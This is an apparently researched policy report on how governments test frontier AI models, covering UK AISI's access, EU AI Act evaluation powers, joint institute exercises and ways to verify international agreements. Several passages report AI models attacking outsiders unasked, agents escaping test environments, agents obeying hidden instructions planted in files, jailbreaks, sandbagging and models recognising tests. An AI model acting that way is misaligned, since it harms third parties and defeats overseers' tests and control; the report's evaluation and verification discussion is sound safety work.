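| GPT-6.2 Astra (Zero Energy) | Mid-November 2026 | 1 December 2026 | About 14 days |

The shortest delay was for a model that the public could not use.

Early access was useful to officials even though nothing was public. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, had the Zero Energy findings before he said on 30 November that it was time to draw a clear line to keep people in control of AI, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. The NCSC also had time to prepare its advice.

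For everyone else, the benefit is less clear. The NCSC wants organisations to repair flaws within hours, so two weeks is a long time to go without a warning. In late November, between the test and its publication, an attack that reportedly used AI disabled online services at the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays Britain's state benefits. Millions of claimants still could not use many of those services on 1 December. No public information connects the attack with an OpenAI model, and the government had not said who was responsible. A warning in mid-November probably wouldn't have prevented the attack, since a large department can't replace its old systems in two weeks, but it might have led other organisations to start work on their own systems sooner.

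OpenAI replied that UK AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the company had launched the model with stricter safeguards and extra security checks for anyone who wanted wider access. If those safeguards work, the public was in little additional danger during the two weeks. Zero Energy can't show whether they work, because the test ran without them.

Depth of access also mattered more than timing here. UK AISI could have run the same test and issued the same warning after the launch if OpenAI still supplied a version without cyber safeguards, but it could not have done so with the public product at any date. The extra days before release are most valuable when a test finds a fault that the developer can repair, as in the safeguard work of 2025, and a model's general skill at hacking is not that kind of fault. OpenAI could have delayed the launch or restricted access further, but there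 is no public sign that it did either because of the Zero Energy result.

Some delay is reasonable, because UK AISI finished its runs only days before the launch and had to check them, write them up and remove anything that would help an attacker. But with much less work, it could have issued a short statement on launch day saying that the model had broken into a defended network every time, that the test had flaws, and that the NCSC's advice would follow.

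OpenAI's September system card included UK AISI's findings on GPT-6 Astra's unrequested attacks, which shows that such findings can be published on the day of release. However, OpenAI decided what went into the card, and its summary of the findings gave no figure for GPT-5.6 Sol. Customers who read the card on 3 September could see that Astra sometimes attacked outsiders, but they could not learn until 28 September that it did so more often than the model it replaced.

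## Other ways to test a foreign model

Britain could test the Astra and Mythos models because OpenAI and Anthropic chose to supply them and the White House did not obstruct this, except for a few weeks in September 2026. Most governments have no such arrangement, and Britain could lose its own again. A government without access can still test models with other institutes, pass a law compelling developers to provide access, or test models whose weights are already public.

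### The pilot exercise of 2024

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested the same model and compared their scores. This pilot was the first exercise of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of government testing bodies formed that year. It could show how much a score depends on the tester, which the joint tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 did not show.

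The institutes used Llama 3.1 405B, a model from the American company Meta. Meta had published the weights, so each institute could run the model without asking the company or the US government. They also chose three public benchmarks that were probably too easy to separate the best models. GSM8K contains school maths problems, SQuAD2.0 contains questions about passages of text, including some that the passages don't answer, and MMMLU tests knowledge in 14 languages.

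According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, the testers aimed to learn how to run a test together, not to discover anything new about the model. Easy benchmarks suit that purpose because when a strong model does badly at school maths, the testers have good reason to suspect their own software.

| Institute | GSM8K, percent correct | SQuAD2.0, F1 score | Prompt for SQuAD2.0 |
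|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9 at first, 96.2 after corrections | 77.5 | Four examples, basic instructions |
| UK | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 73.3 ± 0.4 | No examples, basic instructions |
| US | 96.4 ± 0.5 | 82.7 ± 0.3 | No examples, detailed instructions, step-by-step reasoning |

For GSM8K, all three institutes gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, yet Singapore's first score was 6.5 points below the American one. The teams exchanged code and records of the model's answers and found that their software differed in how it picked out the final answer and how much it let the model write. After corrections, Singapore's score for the same model rose by 6.3 points, or about 83 of the benchmark's 1,319 questions. The British and American scores still differed by 1.6 points, or about 21 questions.

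The differences on SQuAD2.0 were not mistakes. The benchmark compares the words in the model's answer with those in a reference answer. Precision (P) is the share of the model's words that appear in the reference, and recall (R) is the share of the reference's words that the model gave. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

If the reference is "1066" and the model answers "during 1066", precision is one half and recall is 1, so a correct answer scores only 67 percent. Instructions to answer briefly can therefore raise a model's score without improving its understanding. The American team spent extra time on its prompt and scored 9.4 points higher than the British team. That gap is almost as large as the ten-point lead that made o1 look better at hacking than the older models in the American tests.

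Only the American institute ran MMMLU. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. But the testers had written all their worked examples in English, which may have exaggerated the gap.

The pilot shows that a single percentage from a foreign institute means little to a government that doesn't know how the institute got it. Three competent teams that met every week got noticeably different scores from the same public model on easy questions. The institutes suggested agreeing on methods before a test and reporting a range of scores from different prompts.

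### The later exercises

The network's second exercise, in February 2025, had a strand on hacking and another on whether models follow safety rules in different languages. The Australian Government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) names Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom as the exercise's leaders. Singapore ran all the language tests on its own platform, and other members helped to translate and mark the answers. Kenyan staff found that a model answering in Swahili might respond to a harmful request with a warning but still give part of the instructions.

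The third exercise, in July 2025, tested agents. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes its two strands. Singapore led the one on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the one on hacking. The first strand used 158 tasks, half on fraud and half on leaks, in English and eight other languages. Some tasks asked the agent to do something harmful. In others, the request was innocent, but a file the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to send the user's data or money to a stranger. An agent that refused the innocent request also failed, so it couldn't pass by refusing everything.

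Two models acted as agents, one large and closed, the other smaller with open weights. Two more models judged the results, and people then checked the judges' verdicts. The report does not name any of the four models. The agents used imitation tools that could not affect anyone outside the test. UK AISI did not take this precaution in its own hacking tests a year later. Seah and colleagues were mainly interested in methods, so they did not rank the models or judge whether either agent was safe to release.

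*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* examined each institute's role in all three exercises. The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models and built the tools to analyse the results. Australia, France, South Korea and the EU's AI Office ran some tests of their own, but the study found no record of Canada or Kenya running a model in any exercise. Kenya wrote ten of the fraud tasks in 2025, and Singapore ran them. The automatic judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Swahili, so the people best placed to notice the errors had little control over the scoring.

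This limits how much a shared exercise can help a country without good access of its own. Kenya influenced what the network tested and gained experience, but not necessarily the means to repeat the test when the next model came out. We can't tell from the records whether Kenya and Canada wanted a larger role, though Canada's case suggests that money is not the whole explanation.

American participation has also declined. The American institute helped lead the pilot but was absent from the third exercise. Its role in the second is less clear, since the study counts it as a participant but the Australian Government does not list it.

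In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* describes this as a change of mandate as well as name. The United Kingdom became the coordinator, according to Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation*. The ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

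The network now seems to put more effort into guidance than into joint tests. The study found no published exercise after July 2025. When the members met in Seoul in 2026, they had just finished their first guide to good practice, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guide tells outside evaluators how to choose benchmarks, how to get the best performance out of a model, and which settings to record so that others can compare results. The pilot ran into these same problems. But no published exercise has involved a named model before its release, and the guide doesn't give any institute a right to such a test.

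### Which other institutes get models early

Outside Britain and the United States, the evidence of early access is strongest for Japan. Its AI Safety Institute signed a memorandum with Anthropic on 29 October 2025. Japan AISI's *米Anthropic社とMOCを締結しました* (2025) summarises it as an agreement to exchange information and good practice on evaluation methods, and does not mention unreleased models. However, when Anthropic announced a similar agreement with Australia in 2026, it wrote that "early access and technical information sharing" had helped the American, British and Japanese institutes. Japan may therefore have received models early under unpublished terms. The phrase could also describe the three arrangements as a group, with early access going mainly to the American and British institutes.

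The memorandum that the Australian Government (2026) published on 1 April is a statement of intent. Anthropic plans to share what it learns about new capabilities and risks, and to take part in joint safety and security evaluations. The evaluations could include testing before release, but Anthropic didn't promise this in its announcement.

Canada's institute has a memorandum with Cohere, a Canadian developer, according to the Government of Canada's *Question Period Note*, but that is domestic testing. *Anthropic gives Canada’s national cybersecurity agency access to Mythos model* (Reevely and Osman, 2026) reports that when Anthropic widened access to Mythos in June 2026, the Canadian body that received it was the national cybersecurity agency. The agency protects networks, and other organisations were already using the model when it gained access.

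Singapore and South Korea have both run tests for the network, but neither appears to have published an agreement that promises its institute unreleased models. Skill at testing has evidently not been enough to get access to a model before release.

Britain's agreements with other governments don't provide access to models. On 12 November 2026, Narayan, the British AI minister, and his Norwegian counterpart signed a statement on AI in Oslo that covers computing, defence, research, and cooperation between UK AISI and AI Norway on security and testing. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* lists the exchange of good practice and knowledge about advanced systems, but it creates no legal obligations and doesn't mention access to models. Norway is not in the network, so it could learn a good deal about methods from this exchange, but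 it would still have to ask the developers for the models.

The Logic reported in 2024 that leading companies had pushed for institutes to cooperate so that they would not have to submit their models to each one separately. This is understandable, since engineers are busy in the weeks before a launch. But a country that accepts another's results gives up the chance to run its own tests, such as whether the safeguards work in its language.

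### What European law allows

The European Union is the clearest example of a government that has replaced requests with legal powers. Its AI Act applies to general-purpose models, including all the frontier models discussed here. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning risk of large-scale harm.

*Article 92* of the EU's AI Act lets the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules, examine a model if the developer has not supplied enough information to show whether it obeys the Act, or if the office wants to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a formal alert from its panel of scientists. The office must first consult a board of representatives from the member states, and may talk with the developer about its internal tests and safeguards. Article 92 does not require developers to submit every new model or to get the office's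 approval before launch.

When the office does investigate, it can demand far more than UK AISI usually gets. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lists the possible forms of access:

- use of the model through an API
- internal access, up to everything the developer's own employees have
- the source code
- the model weights
- the machines that run the model
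- the ability to inspect and change the model's state while it is working.

The Commission can set a deadline and minimum speeds, and can order the developer to stop logging what the testers do. UK AISI wants similar guarantees about logging but has to negotiate them. The access the Commission demands must suit the purpose of the evaluation, so a routine question about safeguards would probably not justify a request for the weights.

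The Commission can also appoint independent experts to do the work. It has to consider whether an expert shares owners, managers or staff with the developer, and whether the two had a contract in the previous 12 months. This would be an obstacle for many private evaluators, because the leading developers are their main customers. Developers can object to a particular expert, but the Commission decides.

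Under Article 101, a developer that fails to provide access risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of its annual worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with €50 billion in turnover, the maximum would be €1.5 billion. A company might still refuse access and pay the fine to protect its weights, or because its own government had told it not to comply.

A European law can require a developer to provide its model, but the developer's home government can still intervene. In June 2026, for example, an American directive barred all foreign nationals from two Anthropic models. If the European Commission had demanded one of those models at the time, Anthropic could not have obeyed both. It would probably have obeyed the American government, which has power over its staff and servers.

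### Whether the law reaches an unreleased model

The AI Act is much weaker before a model launches. The European Commission explains that the Act covers any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. But the definition in Springlex's *Article 92 Power to conduct evaluations* excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A checkpoint like the one OpenAI gave UK AISI a few days before launch would seem to fit that exclusion.

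Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, reaches a similar view of early testing but finds the law less clear once a company starts using the model itself. Such use can last for months, as when OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it. The Act also covers companies that put an AI system into service "for own use in the Union", which might include an American developer whose European staff worked with an unreleased system. A developer that kept the system in California might not be covered unless Europeans used its output. The Act also exempts systems and models that exist only for scientific research. Pistillo treats the question of internal use as open, and no court appears to have settled it.

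The law does require the developer of a model with systemic risk to assess and reduce the risks throughout the model's life, including during development, before release. Under the Code of Practice, which developers can follow voluntarily to show they are complying, a company should release a model only if the company itself judges those risks acceptable. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, says the Act also requires makers of very capable models to have outside experts test them. European law may therefore lead to independent testing before release without a government tester seeing the model.

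However, one clause in the new regulation lets the Commission order interim measures in urgent cases, including "preventing a general-purpose AI model from being made available on the market". The Commission must have preliminary evidence that the developer has broken the Act, and there must be a risk of serious damage. This suggests that the Commission expects to be able to stop some launches. But "made available" could also refer to further sales of a model that is already out, and evidence is hard to get about a model the Commission has not tested. It might have to rely on the developer's documents or on faults in an earlier version.

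Mythos 5.1 would be a test case for Article 92. Anthropic offered it only to American organisations, so it appears not to have been on the European market. But if its public version, Fable 5.1, is on sale in the EU, the Commission could argue that Article 92 already covers the underlying model, including a version with the safeguards turned off. There is no public sign that the Commission has tried to argue this.

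### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's powers to investigate and fine developers of general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026, a year after the developers' duties began to apply. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the AI Office can now request documents, run evaluations, order corrections and issue fines.

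Until then the Commission had depended on goodwill like everyone else. In May, OpenAI offered it the GPT-5.5 Cyber model, but after four or five meetings with Anthropic it still had no access to Mythos Preview, which only the British institute could test. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that a Commission spokesman would not say whether it had formally asked for Mythos Preview.

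On 29 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* divides them into two sets. One set went to developers and covered security, outside evaluations and how they monitor models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. The recipients included Chinese companies, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), an Arabic news report. The law thus at least lets the AI Office question developers that have no testing agreement with any Western government.

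By September the Commission was building secure environments where it could test the most advanced models itself, and was discussing this with Anthropic and OpenAI (etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026)). Without somewhere safe to keep a model's weights, an office can make little use of a legal right to them. The Commission did not say which models it would test.

On 6 November the AI Office sent more questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about agents that had escaped their test environments. Virkkunen said that the companies had been reporting incidents, as the Act requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She wanted to know how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes her as saying that requests for information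 always come first and that investigations could follow.

After three months of enforcement, the AI Office was still analysing the answers to its questions and had announced no evaluation under Article 92. This is slow compared with UK AISI, which published findings on Mythos Preview six days after the announcement. The comparison is a little unfair, because UK AISI has been building up its tests and staff since 2023, and a regulator has to follow a procedure that will stand up in court.

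Politics may slow the Commission further. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened it with serious consequences. In *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, Soares (2026) reports that researchers and campaigners urged the Commission to use its new powers early, because the first three to six months would shape enforcement for years. A fine against OpenAI or Anthropic for refusing access would almost certainly cause a bigger dispute than the one over Google.

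### The British debate on a legal duty

Britain has so far chosen not to follow the EU, though Narayan has not ruled out a law. According to eWeek, Narayan defended the voluntary system in Parliament on 8 July 2026, saying that UK AISI was already receiving the recent core frontier models of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before release.

His argument was reasonable at the time, since a law seems unnecessary if the companies already cooperate. But less than eight weeks later, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the British testers. The case for voluntary testing now depends on access that was withheld once and has since resumed on unpublished terms.

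The regulator that the Ada Lovelace Institute has proposed would solve part of that problem. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain. Unlike Article 92, such a law could expressly cover models before launch, and a company that refused testing would lose British customers. But an American company with little more than a sales office in Britain might release its model there later than elsewhere.

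A law would also be difficult to draft. eWeek points out that it would have to settle whether testers examine the model alone or the whole agent with its tools, passwords and internet connection. An agent can be dangerous because of the permissions a customer gives it, and those don't exist before release. The law would also need to cover models that a company never sells but uses internally or shares with a few partners, because a duty that begins with public sale would not apply to a model such as Mythos Preview.

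The largest difficulty is the one the EU faces. A British law would not have helped in September if the White House had been prepared to back its request with an export order. Still, a company under informal pressure from Washington could have replied that British law left it no choice, which is a better excuse than a non-binding memorandum. However, the US government might have treated the law itself as a hostile act.

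### Models anyone can download

A government can test a foreign model without the developer's permission once the developer has published the weights. CAISI has no agreement with DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, but evaluated three of its open-weight models and reported the results on 30 September 2025. It compared R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 with four American models on 19 benchmarks, and found the best American model ahead on almost all of them, by the widest margin in software engineering and hacking.

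The security results were more striking. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American reference models. Agents built on it were on average 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to obey malicious instructions planted to divert them from the user's task. The second result probably matters more, because criminals can remove an open model's refusals anyway, whereas hijacking harms legitimate users, such as a business that uses the model for its email.

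CAISI was hardly neutral, since its job includes promoting American AI, and the commerce secretary used the report to argue against relying on foreign models. The choice of reference models and jailbreaks could also have favoured one side. But a Chinese or European laboratory could download the same weights and run its own tests, so a slanted result would be relatively easy to expose. Outsiders cannot check UK AISI's result for GPT-6.2 Astra in the same way, because UK AISI tested a version with the cyber safeguards off, and OpenAI controls who may use that version.

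The drawback of testing a published model is that the results come after release. DeepSeek had released V3.1 about six weeks before CAISI reported, and R1 eight months before. If testers find a serious danger in an open model, the developer can publish a better version but can't recall the copies that people have already downloaded. European law's safety duties also cover open models with systemic risk, but a recall order couldn't retrieve those copies either.

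A government that tested only open models would probably be several months behind. In UK AISI's comparison of July 2026, two recent open models matched closed ones released four to seven months earlier. The government could eventually examine an open model about as capable as today's best closed one, probably in more depth than UK AISI can through an API. But if the closed model's safeguards were weak, attackers would by then have had access to it for months. The government would also learn little from the open model about the closed one's particular faults, such as Mythos 5's readiness to attack outsiders.

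Testers may also lack the computing power to run a model whose weights are open. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights, which take up 810 gigabytes at two bytes each. That is more than the 640 gigabytes of memory in a server with eight 80-gigabyte AI chips. An institute can compress the model to fit, but the pilot listed compression among the small choices that can change a score. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* cites a United Nations estimate that only 5 percent of Africa's AI specialists have adequate computing power.

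### How the routes compare

| Route | When testing happens | Depth of access | Whose consent it needs | Who is left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary deal with a developer, as in Britain | Often before release | Whatever the developer offers, at best with safeguards off | The developer's, and in practice its home government's | Governments the developer has not chosen |
| Shared exercise | After release in the pilot, and no confirmed case before release | Depends on the model, with the leading institutes seeing most | None for an open model | Countries outside the network, and members that do not run the models |
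| EU law | Probably after release in the EU | Up to employee level, including weights | None in law, but the home government could obstruct it | Countries outside the EU |
| Open weights | After release | Full weights, without the developer's own safeguards or training records | None | Anyone without the machines or staff |

None of the alternatives reliably gives a government the kind of access UK AISI had to GPT-6.2 Astra, a closed model, a few days before launch. But to issue a warning like the one that followed the Zero Energy test, a government needs a version without safeguards more than it needs early access. The EU could demand such a version after release, once its test environments are ready.

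Open models could also make the results from closed ones more useful. Suppose Britain and Japan both ran their hacking tests on the same open model. If the British score were regularly ten points higher, Japan could allow for this when Britain reported on a closed model that Japan had not tested. The correction would be rough, since a prompt that helps one model may not help another. But it would cost far less than a second test, and no developer would have to hand over an unreleased model to another government.

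## Whether allied testing could become an agreement between states

Britain tests unreleased American models by invitation. An agreement between states would have to make that access a right. If it included rivals such as the United States and China, it would also need a way to detect cheating by governments.

### The argument that it could

Many of the parts needed for an agreement already exist. The international network of testing institutes has ten members. China and India don't belong to it, but the New York Times report on UK AISI lists them among the countries with similar bodies. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) says that several national institutes and independent evaluators use Inspect, free testing software that UK AISI wrote. Using the same software makes it easier for one country to repeat another's test.

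UK AISI has tested closed models on the developers' own servers, and nothing public suggests that it has ever held their weights. A company can therefore let a foreign government test a model without handing over the weights. UK AISI has also shared results with its American counterpart. It passed on its 2024 findings on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and in July 2026 the two institutes published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model. According to UK AISI, they found Kimi K3 less capable at hacking than the leading closed American models.

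There is some demand for a wider arrangement. In November, Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, called for more international cooperation to test new models (Smout and Piper, *UK PM Burnham to highlight ‘huge risks’ of frontier AI*). The Turing Institute, a British research body, wants governments to set up international testing and verification regimes (Qazinform, *Turing Institute urges action on frontier AI risks*).

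### The argument that it could not

Nearly all the confirmed cases of early access involve Britain and the United States, which are unusually close intelligence allies. Even so, the American government interrupted Britain's access in September. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, counting from the press reports of the hold to those of its reversal. Anthropic had begun withholding Mythos 5.1 more than three weeks before the first report, so the interruption lasted longer than that.

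A rival state would presumably get less access than an ally. Business Standard's *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech* reports that in September a social media account affiliated with Chinese state television criticised Anthropic for keeping its most powerful models from China. It also reports that no lasting American restriction prevented Anthropic from sharing them with Chinese customers. Anthropic had evidently chosen to withhold the models itself, and an agreement between governments would have to override that choice.

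The most useful tests require the most dangerous access. UK AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra with its cyber safeguards off. If OpenAI gave a Chinese institute the same version, a rival government would have a tool that can break into defended networks. The tester would take a risk too, because its questions about weapons might reveal what its experts know.

Companies would also have to trust the tester's security. UK AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests after the July incident and resumed most of its work only around 1 October, after strengthening its controls with help from the National Cyber Security Centre. It described the changes publicly in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). An American company would find it much harder to check whether a Chinese institute had made similar changes.

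Reciprocity is a further problem. Leading Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their models, so Britain and the United States can already test those models without asking. The best American models are closed, so an agreement on mutual testing would give China new access to them, while the United States would mainly gain access to Chinese models before release and to any that China keeps secret.

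### What a foreign tester can establish

A test can establish a minimum level of capability in the checkpoint the developer supplies. For example, GPT-6.2 Astra solved the Zero Energy network in all twelve runs, so the tested version was clearly able to do so.

Many of the rules that states might want concern a maximum. Suppose they agreed that no company may release a model able to break into a defended network unless it has strong safeguards. A successful attack could prove that a model falls under the rule, but a failed one could not prove that it doesn't, since tests often underestimate a model. Tests also leave four other questions open:

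- whether the checkpoint is the model that the developer deploys
- whether the developer has a stronger model that it has kept back
- how much computing power the developer used in training
- whether the model recognised the test and behaved differently.

These gaps do less harm among allies. Britain mostly wants to know what attackers will soon be able to do, and OpenAI gains little by secretly substituting a weaker model for testing. But a government that had accepted limits on its own AI industry would want proof that its rival had accepted them too.

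*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the American research organisation RAND, examines how states could verify that others are keeping to such agreements. It draws on 18 expert interviews and had not been peer reviewed. Under its approach, inspectors would check that the models and test results a developer declares are genuine. To detect computing work that a developer hides, they would also check for unexplained activity at known data centres and for secret data centres.

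The paper proposes six largely independent layers of checks. One uses security features inside AI chips. Two use devices outside the chips, one to read the traffic between them and the other to measure physical signs of activity such as power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and the work of intelligence agencies.

The table matches these and other proposals to the four gaps. Baker and colleagues focus mainly on protecting models, data and code. Some of the other secrets in the last column are inferences.

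| What a test can't show | Proposed check | Maturity | Secrets at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| That the tested model is the deployed one | Chips that log their work, or devices that read traffic between chips | Some chip features are common, but a determined state could probably get round current versions | Weights, code, customers' requests |
| That no stronger model exists | A full account of known data centres, plus whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | Checks that rely on people could start soon, but nobody knows how well they would work | Unreleased projects, intelligence sources |
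| How much computing power training used | Power sensors and a partial repeat of the training | Unsolved technical problems | Training data and methods |
| That the model did not recognise the test | Methods for detecting deliberate underperformance, and more realistic tests | Early research | Test designs, and the weights if testers study the model's inner workings |

### Matching the tested model to the deployed one

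A developer could start by giving the tester a hash of the model, a short fingerprint calculated from the weights. Changing even one weight would almost certainly change the fingerprint. The tester could then recognise the same file later, but would still need to know that the developer's servers were running it.

Chips could provide this evidence. Secure boot lets a chip start only with approved software, and Confidential Computing protects data while the chip is processing it. With such features, a chip could keep a trustworthy log that inspectors could analyse without seeing the model. But every government involved would have to trust the chip's supplier, and China might not believe a log from an American chip. Replacing insecure chips across the industry would also be very expensive.

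Alternatively, inspectors could attach network taps, devices that both sides have vetted, to record what passes between the chips. A small cluster of computers that both sides trust could then repeat some of the recorded work. If a developer secretly used another model for a share f of its answers, and inspectors repeated n answers chosen at random, their chance of finding at least one false answer would be

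1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 1 percent of answers were false, a sample of 300 would expose the deception about 95 percent of the time. This assumes that the right model always reproduces its answers exactly, but small differences in how chips order and round their calculations can change the result. Baker and colleagues include this among the problems engineers would have to control.

Even if the released model matched the tested one perfectly, its tools and safeguards could differ. A customer might give it better tools than the tester did, or the developer might remove a safeguard after the test.

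### Finding a model that the developer keeps back

A hidden model matters even if the developer never sells it. In late November, UK AISI warned the prime minister, Andy Burnham, in a letter that AI companies were now using AI to build their next models and that this seemed to be speeding up development. A company's most important model may therefore be one that only its own staff use, and a tester with API access to another model cannot find it.

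Baker and colleagues would look for unexplained computing power instead. Developers need thousands of AI chips for months to train a frontier model. If inspectors could account for all the work in every large data centre, a developer would have nowhere to train a secret model. Satellite images and intelligence could help inspectors look for data centres that a government had not declared.

This would miss smaller projects, which the paper deliberately leaves out. A developer might improve an existing model with far less computing power, and a government might run a stolen copy. Geoffrey Irving, formerly UK AISI's chief scientist, has said AI companies' security would not stop an adversarial country from stealing their models (Butcher, 2026, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*).

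The checks that rely on people are also less independent than they look, because a government that put only loyal people on a secret project would weaken whistleblowing, interviews and intelligence at once. If each of the three missed half of all violations independently, only one violation in eight would escape them all. The share would be higher if they tended to miss the same violations.

An agreement that required states to allow tests would still have one clear advantage over Britain's present arrangements, because a refusal would itself be a breach. Baker and colleagues point out that under nuclear non-proliferation rules, inspectors can treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation. Britain could not draw that conclusion when Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI, because Anthropic broke no known agreement.

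### Measuring the computing power used in training

Two models can get the same score after very different amounts of training, so a test result can't show whether a developer obeyed a limit on computing power. Inspectors could estimate the amount from the hardware:

operations = number of chips × top speed of each chip × time × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of the chips' top speed that the training uses. Take 10,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations per second. Over 90 days, they perform about 2.3 × 10²⁵ operations at 30 percent utilisation and about 3.1 × 10²⁵ at 40 percent. If inspectors couldn't tell which figure was right, the developer could hide a second training run a third as large as the one it declared.

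Power meters can narrow estimates of how hard chips worked, because chips generally use more electricity under heavier loads. Inspectors could also repeat selected parts of the training to check whether the declared data and code produce the declared model. Nobody yet knows how to do this reliably when a developer designs its code to fool the check. The check would also require access to training data and methods, which companies guard almost as closely as the model's weights.

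*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) accepts that many of the ideal verification tools are not yet feasible, but argues that measures such as inspecting data centres can often substitute for them. Relying on inspections would make an agreement possible sooner but harder to sell politically, because a government that won't let an ally test a model before release is unlikely to let a rival's inspectors into the data centre where it runs.

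### Models that recognise a test

Proof that the right model took a test doesn't show how that model would behave elsewhere. The model may deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging, or follow the rules only while it believes it is being watched. Either can happen without the developer intending it. UK AISI has already faced this uncertainty with GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's newer models.

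Testers can try to make a test look like ordinary use, but they leave many clues. In April 2026, UK AISI described running OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, in an isolated part of its research platform. Despite initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred the identity of one of its human operators, and pieced together a timeline of some of its research. A foreign government's tests would probably have their own patterns that a model could learn.

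The institute also published a comparison of ten methods for detecting sandbagging in December 2025. But it wrote in its letter to Burnham that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence shows they will be adequate for much more capable systems (The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*).

The hardest gap to close is that testers can't easily tell why a model gave a particular answer. Better chips and sensors could show which model took the test and what it answered, but they would do little to explain the answer. For that, testers would probably have to study the computations inside the model, using either the weights or tools that run on the developer's machines. The Turing Institute wants developers to build future models so that others can monitor them, which might help, but an agreement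 would first have to define what counts as monitorable.

### How soon states could verify an agreement

Baker and colleagues conclude that states could eventually become confident in such checks, but that people will probably still be able to circumvent the technical layers until research advances substantially. They want pilot programmes and attempts to defeat the proposed devices, and suggest that AI safety institutes fund some of the work. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think UK AISI could build a research programme on a subject such as verification with ARIA, Britain's agency for high-risk research. This would be a useful project for UK AISI because it can't count on getting the next model.

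A crisis might help states reach an agreement sooner. Baker and colleagues point to the Cuban Missile Crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001, after which states, including rivals, cooperated more quickly and deeply than before. A crisis would make states willing to sign an agreement, but they would still need tested equipment, which is a good reason to start the research early.

Verification could itself expose trade secrets or concentrate information and power in whoever runs it, so Baker and colleagues suggest that several parties should have to approve any enforcement. Even perfectly verified compliance offers little protection if the agreed test doesn't measure the danger.

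### Burnham's Manchester Compact

The most prominent proposal for a wider agreement is Burnham's plan for Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of the world's largest economies. At the United Nations in September, he promised global standards meant to ensure "the transparency and access we need", according to NDTV's *UK To Put AI At Heart Of Its G20 Presidency In 2027*. His model was the small working groups that the G20 formed during the 2008 financial crisis, which agreed on principles for each country to put into effect (ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU para proteger "infraestructuras críticas"* (2026)).

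Burnham gave more detail to a parliamentary committee on 30 November. The agreement, which he calls the Manchester Compact, would be based on human control of AI, openness about risks, independent verification and public benefit. Independent experts would check how developers manage risks, and he said they could be "potentially embedded within the AI labs", according to the transcript in Byrne's *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026).

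So far, the plan does not include mutual testing. The experts could be private auditors the companies choose, and nothing published gives one government a right to test another country's models. In 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, Burnham offered UK AISI's expertise to other countries, but Britain can't share access to models that belong to American companies.

Burnham wants an agreement urgently, and UK AISI is due to publish proposed international standards before the G20 leaders meet in Miami in December, according to 10 Downing Street. But the leaders are not due to agree on the compact until they meet in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027 (IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*). Burnham told MPs that this would be too late.

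Officials are thinking in two stages, according to a Greek summary by enikos.gr of Politico's reporting. Governments would first agree on technical standards that the companies could largely police themselves. A formal agreement on regulation would come later, and the United States, China or both would probably resist it. One person familiar with the talks described the approach as almost a "coalition of the willing". Such a coalition could start without the two largest AI powers, but its members would then have few frontier models of their own for each other to test.

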